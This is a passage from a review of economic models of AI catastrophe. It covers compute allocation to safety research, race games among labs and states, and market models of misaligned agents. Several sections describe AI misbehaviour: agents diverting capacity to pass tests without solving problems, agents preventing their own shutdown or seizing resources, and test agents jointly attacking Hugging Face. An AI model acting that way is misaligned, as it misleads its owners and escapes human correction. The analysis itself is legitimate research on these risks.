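These minimums are optimistic because they leave no computing power for developing the model. Gan also describes a plan that would work in practice if productivity were at least 0.69 times the estimate. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then does the same development it would have done at full speed. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development takes 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest goes to safety research. If productivity is 0.69 times the estimate, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers receive nothing until development ends, so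 they lose 13% of the value of five years of services. Gan can't say whether any plan would keep both promises if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the estimate.

The plan relies on early discoveries still applying to much more capable models. If half of that knowledge became useless along the way, even the productivity Gan estimates would be too low for the plan to work.

Gan derived that estimate from a judgement by the AI Futures Project that a strict safety regime could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated the regime as a 12-month pause and calculated that, to produce that fall, a month of research with 5% of the company's computing power would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has measured how much any piece of safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe, and Gan calls the productivity of safety research the one number on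 which both promises depend.

If safety research achieved nothing, limiting capability research so that development took 30 months would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer with each dangerous model. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points. The first model is fairly safe to wait with, and after the pause the company would have enough extra computing power to get through the dangerous levels faster. This reduction could disappear if rushing made each step more dangerous, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn it might.

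If a regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is, it can fix how much computing power goes to each use and know when each model will arrive, but not how dangerous it will be. If it enforces the risk ceiling, the length of the delay is uncertain. In Gan's simulation of one such rule, the delay is 12 months if safety research is as productive as estimated, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

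## Races between developers, from the 2016 model to pacing in 2026

The rival in Gan's model of risk ceilings never reacts, but other models focus on how developers react to each other. In these models, each developer chooses how careful or how fast to be, knowing that the others are choosing too, and the risk of disaster depends on the equilibrium they reach.

### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report published in a journal in 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

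A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters. A team that gives up all its precautions gains one point in the race, which is small compared with the differences in capability when μ is large.

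Suppose two teams are racing, with e = 1 and μ = 2, and neither knows either team's capability. Each wins half the time. If a team cuts its safety slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by ε. The gain and the loss are equal, so neither team cuts its safety, and there is no disaster. If μ is only 1, the same cut raises the chance of winning by ε, and both teams reduce their safety to one half.

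If μ is again 2 but each team knows its own capability x, each team chooses a safety level of x/2. A weak team chooses a low safety level because it would otherwise almost certainly lose.

If both teams know both capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap between them, Δ. When the leader's safety is s, the second team can overtake only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. That would be worth s − Δ to it, whereas losing is worth s(1 − e). The leader therefore has to choose a safety of Δ/e (or 1, if Δ/e is larger) to make overtaking pointless. The risk of disaster in the two-team case is:

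| Capabilities | Nobody knows any | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.9 and 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous, though the second row shows that it doesn't always. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that rivals compete less when they discover that they are far apart in capability, but may start cutting corners on safety when they discover that they are close. Even in the original model, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own when skill and enmity both matter little.

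Adding teams usually increases the danger. With five teams instead of two, the average risks in the table become 60%, 67% and 67%. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

Any team in this model could choose complete safety, so all of the danger comes from competition. This assumption isolates the effect of the race but leaves out the possibility that even a careful developer fails. The teams also choose only once, so no team can respond to a rival cutting corners.

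### More firms, less safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. They found that when the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

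A much simpler example shows why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending on speed, and its AGI is safe with a probability equal to the fraction of its resources it spends on safety. In equilibrium, two equal firms each spend one third of their resources on speed, three firms spend two fifths, and five spend four ninths, so the risk of disaster rises from 33% to 40% to 44%. The risk rises because a firm that already accounts for half of the spending on speed can gain less from its rivals by spending more than a firm that accounts for a fifth.

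Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical number of firms, above which they all keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that succeeds. Suppose a safe success is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and every firm loses 4 in a disaster, whoever causes it. If the risk is 10%, winning is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If extra competitors push the risk to 30%, winning is worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, and every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But losing to an equally dangerous rival is worse, at −1.2. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, that firms that will suffer from a catastrophe anyway may as well take part and hope to win.

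Whether a limit on computing power makes AGI safer also depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make the AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical number it makes the AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with two or three developers and improve it in a crowded one.

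According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to slowing down should lead its competitors to do the same, and all of them may end up better off. This would give AI companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation that binds the whole industry.

### When restraint can last

Firms can also slow down, watch what a rival does, and speed up again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied when two profit-seeking firms would restrain each other in this way without government intervention. The question had become topical because the heads of several AI companies had endorsed pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development so that safety work can keep up.

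In their model, each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold there is no danger. Above it, there is a hazard of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. A firm's profit is proportional to

exp(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Here α exceeds β, so both firms profit if they advance together.

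Suppose developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 40% a year (α = 0.4) and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20% a year (β = 0.2). The safety threshold moves at half of full speed, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. Firms discount the future at 30% a year, which is high enough to keep the value of endless growth finite. If both firms pace themselves along the threshold, their profits grow at 10% a year without risk, and the future is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 times a year's current profit. If both race, profits grow at 20% a year, and the future is worth 1/(0.1 + λ) times a year's current profit.

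| Hazard above the threshold | Value of both pacing | Value of both racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 5 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 15% a year | 5 | 4 | Either racing or pacing |
| 25% a year | 5 | 2.9 | Only pacing |

A firm's best choice changes when the hazard passes (1 − g)(α − β), which is 10% a year here, and again when it passes (1 − g)α, which is 20%. Below 10%, the extra growth is worth the danger even if the rival races too. Above 20%, a leading firm gains by dropping back to the threshold for a while even if its rival never slows down, because the hazard it avoids is larger than the 20% a year in growth it gives up. Between the two, a firm does best to copy its rival. At a hazard of 15%, both would be better off pacing, but if each expects the other to race, they both race, and the chance of disaster within ten years is 78%.

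Greater danger, faster progress in safety and more patient firms all make restraint easier. But if both firms start above the threshold, they have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, while the hazard continues. At a hazard of 15%, they will wait up to about a year. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, they race instead, even though neither would have raced from a safer starting point.

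Pacing also depends on what each firm can see. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model affects profits and risk, and becomes visible to the rival, only when the firm deploys it after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead that its rival will never close. The threat of a renewed race still deters this if the delay is less than about three years at a hazard of 15%, or about six months at 11%. Outside evaluators who report on a company's internal models would shorten the delay, so they could make pacing possible where it otherwise would not be.

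This is the most hopeful of the models of competing firms, but it requires both firms to know exactly where the safety threshold is. Researchers can't yet measure such a threshold, and if a firm believed its lead was larger than its rival believed it to be, it would appear to be cheating.

Two months earlier, the same economists had reached less reassuring results about trust in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In its model, a firm that stops development can never restart, and the danger ends when the last firm stops. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by the time the risk of disaster from continuing equals the percentage growth in profit. For example, if another month of development would raise profits by 2%, both stop by the time that month would also carry a 2% risk of disaster. If firms learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria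 in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

Each firm in that model may also suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. Racing to disaster is the only equilibrium when this suspicion is strong, but when it is moderate the firms may stop at once or race forever. Better monitoring can at first make this worse, because a firm that will soon hear about its rival's decision has more reason to wait for the rival to stop first.

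### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much competition speeds up development. He put three competing labs into the scenario from his work on computing power. They get through it in 18 months, with the same 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all had to follow one rule, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

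Each lab picks one share of its computing power for capability research and keeps to it throughout. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three would have earned. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize, and earlier arrival improves a lab's odds. A lab that arrives a month sooner gains about 2.75% in expected payoff, 0.25% from being paid earlier and 2.5% from its better chance of the prize. It counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds for the industry. It therefore keeps speeding up until saving a month adds three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, to the hazard. In symbols, the limit is

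Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's lead on the odds, and π the prize's share of everything at stake. Under a common rule, no lab gets ahead of another and the labs count all of the hazard, so the limit is only r, or 0.25%.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
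| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The 18 months are an assumption rather than a prediction. They rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, as do the 75%, the productivity of safety research and the number of labs. Gan also kept the shares of 50% for capability research and 5% for safety, and assumed that the prize is half of what is at stake, the discount rate is 3% a year, and computing power doubles every six months. He then chose κ so that three competing labs would pick the 50% share for capability research. The 69 months follow from all these values.

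These results also depend heavily on growth in computing power, which increases nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months, so that 0.06% of it is eventually enough to finish. Gan's model doesn't allow for the possibility that labs might buy far fewer chips if they had to hold back their research. Also, 69 months may not be the best length for society, because the labs' joint payoff leaves out the customers who would wait for better AI and the people outside the labs who would die in a catastrophe.

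Gan's finding that the prize drives the race is also less secure because it depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first, so that speed no longer affects who wins, would close 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. But if each lab first had to count all the hazard it causes, racing would fall to 3.1% of computing power, and removing the prize after that would close only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The two causes reinforce each other because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger needs only a third as much reason to hurry.

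In this model, one lab slowing down alone achieves little. If it cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Publishing every discovery immediately would work as well as the common rule, because no lab could then get ahead. In practice, labs release their work late and incompletely, and foreign rivals can read it too.

Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to safety controls and audits that AI companies signed in September 2026. In the model, the accord would not slow the race, because each lab could still choose its research share and would gain as much from speed as before. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that only speed affects the prize. The accord could still reduce the risk from 75% to about 54% if it led every lab to raise its safety share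 from 5% to 25%, even though the labs would put all their remaining computing power into capability research. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4%. The model can't determine how much safety research the audits would produce, or how well the audits would work.

### Two states and one disaster

When the competitors are states, two models of 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether fear of disaster can stop them. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considered two states that are each able to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability q the AGI is safe, and it is worth V to the leader and nothing to the follower. Otherwise each state suffers a loss of D. The payoffs are

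Leader: qV − (1 − q)D − I

Follower: −(1 − q)D

The disaster term appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. A state prefers to go first whenever V is above I/q, however large D is. Suppose q is 0.8, I is 8 and D is 100. Each state wants to be first if V is above 10, but deploying has a positive expected value for the leader only if V is above 35. Tan calls the range from 10 to 35 the "suicide region". At V = 20, the leader's expected payoff is −12 and the follower's is −20, so both states rush to deploy. If D is ten times as large, the region runs from 10 to 260.

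It can get worse if each state thinks its own AI is the safer one. Suppose each believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 85% and its rival's with probability 75%. With D at 100, going first seems to each state to prevent an expected loss of 10, which is more than the cost of 8. Each would deploy an AGI worth nothing just to stop the other from deploying one.

The cancellation relies on the strong assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys at once with the same chance of disaster. If both could wait, each would get 0 instead of −12 or −20. Tan contrasts the race with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan also mentions a RAND Corporation model in which states can cooperate if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. That model describes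 states deciding whether to start a race, while Tan's describes states near the end of one.

Tan proposes either penalizing the leader for deploying unsafe AGI or sharing the prize with the follower. The penalty must be twice D to make the leader as careful as a planner who counts both states' losses, and Tan admits that nobody could post that much collateral. In the example, giving the follower 42% of the prize would have the same effect. Economists and philosophers have discussed similar promises between companies, called windfall clauses, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds one to Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

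Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest. (Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.) In their model, each of two states either races, with an assumed 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. A safe win is worth 1, and a disaster costs both states C. Suppose that the states are equally capable, that losing is worth nothing, and that a state which races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. If C is 4, a state's payoffs are:

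| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| It races | 0.20 | −0.18 |

When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best to copy the other, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Roussel and colleagues call this a world of trust. If C is lower, both states race whatever they expect of each other, and if it is higher, both pause. When one state is well ahead, it may pause for safety while the weaker state races to overtake it. This happens for C between 1.4 and 3.6 if the leader would win 88% of the time when both pause.

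The step from 1.6 to 8.9 shows how close this model is to Tan's. If a state pauses while its rival races, the risk of disaster falls only from 15% to 12%, because the rival will probably win anyway. Most of the risk is the same whether or not the state pauses, so it cancels out of the comparison, as in Tan's payoffs, and only an enormous C makes pausing alone worthwhile. If the rival pauses too, the risk falls to zero, so a moderate C is enough to make pausing worthwhile.

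The word "moratorium" is somewhat misleading here, because a state that pauses is still in the race. If both states pause, one of them still builds a perfectly safe superintelligence and wins. This makes pausing more attractive than a ban under which nobody wins, and the model assumes that time will solve the safety problem.

### Why the advice differs

In all these models, a disaster hurts every competitor. Whether this deters them depends on how much one competitor's restraint lowers the risk. In Tan's model, it has no effect. In Gan's, each lab controls a third of the hazard. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leading firm that stays at the safety threshold removes the danger for as long as it leads. People who disagree about whether a careful developer should slow down alone are therefore partly disagreeing about how close its rivals are.

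The models also differ on whether developers can retaliate against a rival that cheats. Gan's labs fix their research shares for the whole period, so a lab that breaks a voluntary pledge faces no retaliation, and the pledge collapses. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can go back to racing as soon as they see a rival do so, and this threat can deter both from racing. But their game has no finishing line. If the first developer to reach some level of AI wins everything, a rival who notices the cheating in the last few months may have no time to retaliate. For this reason, Tan expects verification to calm a race in its early years but set off a sprint near the end, when one state sees that the other is about to succeed.

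This also helps to explain why information is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model but useful in Fudenberg and Koh's. In the first model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose their level of safety once. Firms in the second learn whether a rival has kept to the agreed pace, and can respond. An inspector who reported only whether a company was complying would give rivals this information without telling them much about the company's capability, though in practice it may be hard to check a company's pace without revealing how far it has got.

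Making victory less valuable reduces the danger in most of these models. Armstrong and colleagues get this result by lowering enmity, Tan by sharing the prize, and Roussel and colleagues by making defeat less costly. In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of the stakes lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. Fudenberg and Koh's model is an exception. In the earlier example, raising β, which measures how much a rival's progress damages a firm's profit, from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the hazard needed to sustain pacing from 10% a year to 5%. Two firms that mostly take profits from each other gain little by racing side by side, so each has more to lose from provoking the other. Fiercer rivalry can therefore support restraint, provided that each firm can see what the other is doing and has time to respond.

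## Misaligned AI inside a market economy, from 2022

In most economic models of growth and of races, the AI system makes no choices. It raises output or wins a prize, and with some probability it kills everyone. In 2022, economists began to analyse the misaligned system itself. They then built models in which it divides resources or copies itself, and markets may or may not keep it in check.

### Whose aims?

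Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, separated two problems that writers on AI had often treated as one. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, counting everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it makes users more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and keeps running it, the system is doing what he wants, and the polarisation is an externality.

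Better engineering could solve Mark's problem in the first case but not in the second, which calls for taxes, laws or social norms. Because people disagree about what society should want, Korinek and Balwit ask only that a system respect widely agreed choices, such as avoiding human extinction.

Their paper is conceptual and has no equilibrium model, so it can't show how much misalignment would remain if firms competed and people could refuse to buy from them.

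### Software that copies itself

Ely and Szentes (2024) modelled that competition in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. In their economy, a machine is a unit of hardware whose software divides its output between copies of itself and consumer goods. People own the firms and decide how much electricity each machine gets, but they can't rewrite the software.

Suppose a machine produces 3 units of output and then wears out. Efficient software makes one copy of the machine, to replace it, and 2 units of consumer goods. A copying error creates software that makes 1.1 copies and 1.9 units of goods. If buyers can't tell the two versions apart, the number of machines running the faulty one grows by 10% each round, so after 50 rounds there are 117 times as many.

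If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can eliminate faulty machines. Nobody pays for them, so firms can't recover the cost of running them at full power, and the machines die out. But Ely and Szentes prove that this protection fails if buyers' information is even slightly imperfect. Suppose buyers can see how many copies a machine made, with an error of up to 0.1 either way, and larger errors are steadily rarer. They detect software that makes 5% too many copies one time in eight, often enough to eliminate it if they then refuse its copies. They detect software that makes 0.1% too many only once in 20,000 times, so it spreads. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make only more machines, and people consume nothing.

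This result depends on the kind of error. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, software that made 0.1% too many copies would be detected 0.5% of the time, and buyers could eliminate it. Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming that the probability of an error has no sudden jumps, so it falls gradually to zero at the largest possible error. Their more basic assumption is that a machine installs its own software on whatever hardware it makes.

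People in this model can unplug any machine, but that doesn't save them. Electricity is free in the final equilibrium, so no firm gains by switching a machine off, and the model has no government that could act for everyone.

*The Selfish Machine* objects to a similar argument by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. It points out that people choose which AI systems to keep and may select for docility and obedience, even in a ruthless market. This is a good objection when people can observe the trait they want. The buyers in Ely and Szentes's model also select, but they can't select against a difference too small to see.

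### Agents that police each other

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, removed all human control and asked whether AI agents could keep one another aligned with human welfare. Half the agents grow barley and half grow hops, and they must trade in pairs to make beer. Each agent gives some of its beer to people and uses the rest to acquire new farms. A new farm inherits its owner's constitution, a short list of written principles. Agents that share with people expand more slowly, so selfish agents take over unless others refuse to trade with them.

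Refusing selfish partners isn't enough to keep selfish agents from spreading. If every agent shares and refuses selfish partners, an agent that drops the refusal rule loses nothing, because it never meets a selfish agent. Once enough agents have dropped the rule, selfish ones can find partners and spread. Chassang proves that a stricter rule, under which agents also refuse any partner that lacks the same rule, survives rare intruders.

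However, intruders may keep arriving. If these enforcers give half their beer to people, they grow faster than selfish agents only while fewer than a third of all agents are selfish. If every agent became selfish, enforcers would have to reach more than two thirds of the population before they grew faster again. In a population of ten, if agents rarely switched type and switches were equally likely in both directions, enforcers would make up only about 0.2% of agents in the long run.

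Chassang's remedy is a "pragmatic" enforcer, which shares and refuses partners only when its own kind forms a large majority. Otherwise it behaves selfishly, so it loses nothing by being outnumbered. Under certain conditions, a population of pragmatic and selfish agents is entirely pragmatic at least half the time, and people then receive their share.

Chassang also had a language model play the game, with 100 farms over 100 rounds. The initial constitutions all told agents to give people at least half their beer, though the pragmatic one lowered this to 30% with selfish partners.

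| Initial constitution | Beer given to people | Share of all beer | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Share, and refuse selfish partners | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Also refuse partners without such a rule | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic version | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

Sharing declined under all four. Under the first three, it averaged about 6% over the last twenty rounds. Chassang sped up the process by replacing 40% of farms in every round and having agents rewrite their principles often, so the experiment is better evidence about which rules last longer than about how long any rule would last.

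The agents must be able to read each other's constitutions and must depend on each other. Chassang accepts that the approach can't work if production becomes heavily concentrated. For example, an agent that could grow both barley and hops would have nothing to fear from exclusion. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds a similar limit when people reward aligned systems over others. Once AI is sufficiently able to sustain itself without people, selection favours no alignment at all, however accurately people direct their rewards.

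Chassang sees an early parallel in a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents shared methods on a message board, and at least one went along partly because others were already doing it. Another refused because the attack was unethical. The incident is evidence that ideas can spread among agents. The reports don't suggest that any agent fully copied itself, so it isn't evidence that selfish agents outgrow the rest.

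### Prices as a form of discipline

In both models, selection changes what the agents pursue. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) keeps the agent's aims fixed and studies how prices affect its behaviour. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

Each firm has a fixed amount of computing capacity, and an AI agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task. A coding agent, for instance, might write software that customers need, or it might use the capacity to pass tests without solving the problem. The unauthorised task earns a proxy score, which the owner doesn't value. (Pinter takes the idea of an incomplete proxy from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.) If b is the capacity diverted to this task, the agent maximises

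m × profit + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

Here m is the share of its profit that the firm expects to keep, ψ is how much the agent cares about its score, and b₀ sets how quickly further diversion becomes less attractive to the agent. The owner knows all this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity. The owner hires workers after the agent has chosen.

In Pinter's main example, if every agent halves its useful work, output falls by 13%. Firms want fewer workers at the old wage, so wages also fall by 13% until everyone has a job again. Because useful capacity is now scarcer and the labour used with it is cheaper, a little more useful work adds 74% more to profit than it did before, which gives the agents a reason to return to it. Diminishing returns alone would make this increase 59%, so lower wages account for the smaller part of it.

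Diversion also creates the risk of a loss that affects everyone. In the example, if agents divert a share X of all capacity, the probability of losing 99% of output is 1 − exp(−5X). This loss cuts profits but not the agents' scores, so agents who expect more diversion elsewhere expect less reward from useful work and divert more themselves. The feedback would disappear if the loss reduced scores and profits by the same proportion.

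### How two outcomes become possible

An agent stops diverting capacity when the profit it gives up equals the score it gains. With Pinter's numbers, this happens when

m × 0.2 × (1 − X)^(−0.8) = 0.023/(0.1 + X)

The term (1 − X)^(−0.8) represents the discipline of scarcity and wages, and it rises with diversion. But m falls as the common loss becomes more likely. The equation has three solutions:

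| Capacity diverted | Chance of the common loss | Expected output after losses, compared with no diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 16% |
| 87% | 99% | 1.5% |

If agents expect 10% of capacity to be diverted, each diverts about 8%, but if they expect 50%, each diverts about 56%. As agents keep revising their expectations in this way, diversion settles at 3% from any starting point below 35% and at 87% from any point above it. The middle solution, 35%, is therefore a tipping point between two stable outcomes for the same technology and the same agents. The worse outcome can arise without any agent planning a disaster or coordinating with others.

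### Too much capacity, or too little

Pinter then lets owners choose how much capacity to install. In a one-sector economy, they install too much. Each owner takes wages and the common risk as given, but when all of them expand, they bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages diversion. This diversion makes the common loss more likely, which encourages still more diversion. In one example, owners choose a capacity of 1, but the best capacity for society is about 0.86. The last unit they install uses resources worth 0.200 in welfare terms and brings society only 0.141.

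With two sectors, the opposite can happen. Suppose one sector makes software and the other makes devices, and customers need both. In Pinter's example, the software agents divert 61% of their capacity and the device agents only 0.25%. Extra device capacity produces more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful software work then pays better, so the software agents divert less. An extra unit of device capacity lowers total diversion by about 0.02 units, while an extra unit of software capacity raises it by about 0.63. The market invests too little in devices because device makers don't count the useful software work they encourage.

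A small tax on software capacity would therefore raise welfare, and a small tax on device capacity would lower it. The same tax on both would still help. But if customers could easily substitute devices for software, expanding device capacity would no longer reduce total diversion, and the case for more investment in it would disappear. Governments would need good estimates for each sector before setting different taxes, and Pinter doesn't claim to have them.

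Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating harder. More verification doesn't always help, because it raises useful production and wages, which weakens the agents' incentive to do useful work. But in the one-sector model, welfare rises if all firms move a little of their spending from capacity to verification.

### Asking language models for the numbers

To get a sense of realistic values, Pinter asked four language models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to assess an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Each model estimated three times how strongly agents would value their scores, how likely a common loss would be if the agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would remain after such a loss.

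The central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, and that the chance of a common loss during the year is between 0.1% and 1.3%. All twelve sets of answers give a single equilibrium, and feedback from common risk raises diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

These results are weak evidence that the danger is small. As Pinter acknowledges, low diversion is mostly an input, since the language models effectively supplied the amount that agents would divert if there were no common risk. The twelve answers also came from four models trained on much of the same text, so they are not independent, and none is based on measurements of real firms. Pinter suggests estimating the economic model from data on how much capacity agents actually divert.

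The losses in these answers are also far smaller than an existential catastrophe. In the central answers, people keep 80% to 90% of their income, so even the most pessimistic of them implies an average loss of about 0.24% of a year's income. The model can't represent extinction because it measures welfare by the logarithm of consumption, which makes losing everything infinitely bad.

### Does the agent need the firm to succeed?

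Prices limit how much capacity Pinter's agent diverts only because the agent values the firm's profit. In the example with three solutions, if the agent put about 16% less weight on profit relative to its score, the good equilibrium would vanish and agents would divert about 90% of capacity. An agent that put no weight on profit would divert everything, whatever happened to wages. Pinter's agents do value profit, and they never divert everything because firms in the model can't produce anything without useful AI, which makes the last unit of useful work extremely profitable.

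The agent also takes prices and the common risk as given, which is reasonable for one small firm among thousands. But many firms might rent their agents from the same provider. In an extension, Pinter lets a single controller direct the agents of many firms, with the sum of the firms' profits and the agents' scores as its objective. The controller takes into account that diversion lowers its clients' wage bills, which makes diversion more attractive, and that it exposes all of them to the common loss, which makes it less attractive.

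Either effect can be stronger. In the example with three solutions, a single controller of every firm would divert nothing, because the first unit of diversion would cost its clients about 13 times what it added to their scores. Without the common risk, all else equal, separate agents would divert 1.4% of capacity and a single controller about 8%. Concentration therefore helps when the shared danger is large and the controller cares about the profits at stake. A controller that valued only its score would have no reason to hold back, and its diversion would affect every firm at once.

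Pinter's model also assumes that the agent can only divide the capacity its owner installs and can't obtain more. If diverting 10% of its capacity for a year let the agent seize another 20% from elsewhere, then the next year it could do all its former useful work and still have capacity left over for its score. Even an agent that cared only about profit might then start by diverting capacity, for the reason that the power-seeking theorems describe.

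Pinter suggests that an agent might value profit because the firm's revenue pays for its computing power. That reason would disappear if the agent could get computing power without the firm. The other two models also make the system depend on something it can't take for itself, which is electricity in Ely and Szentes's economy and trading partners in Chassang's. Without that dependence, prices could even give an agent more reason to seize useful capacity as it became scarcer and more valuable.

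## The models side by side: assumptions, numbers and conclusions

Each family of models assumes something that another family is meant to explain. For example, Jones's planner can always switch the AI off, whereas the power-seeking theorems give conditions under which an optimal agent would prevent its own shutdown.

| Family | Who decides | Fixed from outside | Meaning of catastrophe | Main omissions | Advice it can support |
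|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency models | An AI system, and a person who sets its objective or controls its off switch | The objective, the person's error rate, the system's beliefs | Human welfare falls without limit, or the system does harm that a person would have blocked | Rival developers, prices, dates | Don't over-reward what is easy to measure; keep the power to correct or stop the system |
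| Power-seeking theorems | A single agent, usually an optimal one | The environment and the set of possible goals | None; the nearest thing is an agent that avoids shutdown | People, institutions and, in most versions, training | Ask developers for a specific reason to expect that a system won't seek power |
| Growth models | One planner for all of humanity | The hazard rate and the growth that AI brings | Usually, everyone dies | Why AI would kill people, and whether anyone could still stop it | How much risk to accept, when to stop, how much to spend on safety |
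| Race games | Competing developers or states | The value of winning, and how speed or carelessness creates danger | A disaster that hurts every competitor | The AI system's own choices, and most losses to outsiders | Common limits on speed, monitoring of rivals, smaller or shared prizes |
| Market models | AI agents, their owners and their customers | What the agents want, or how errors change it | People consume nothing, or lose nearly all output | Agents that take resources by force | Taxes on computing capacity, verification, agents that depend on each other |

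Economists can't take their hazard rate from the computer scientists' models, because those models don't produce one. To turn the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown into an annual probability of extinction, an economist would need to know which goals training produces, how many such agents people deploy, and how often one of them succeeds.

Even a crude connection between the families of models can change the advice. With γ = 2 and a hazard of 1% a year, Jones's planner runs the AI for 4.5 years and accepts a 4% risk of extinction. Expected utility is then 6.08, slightly better than the 6 from never starting. If there is a 10% chance that nobody can switch the AI off after those 4.5 years, and the hazard then continues until everyone is dead, the total risk rises to 14% and expected utility falls to about 5.5, so the planner should not start.

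### Where the hazard figures come from

In every kind of model, someone has to supply the probability of disaster. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophe.

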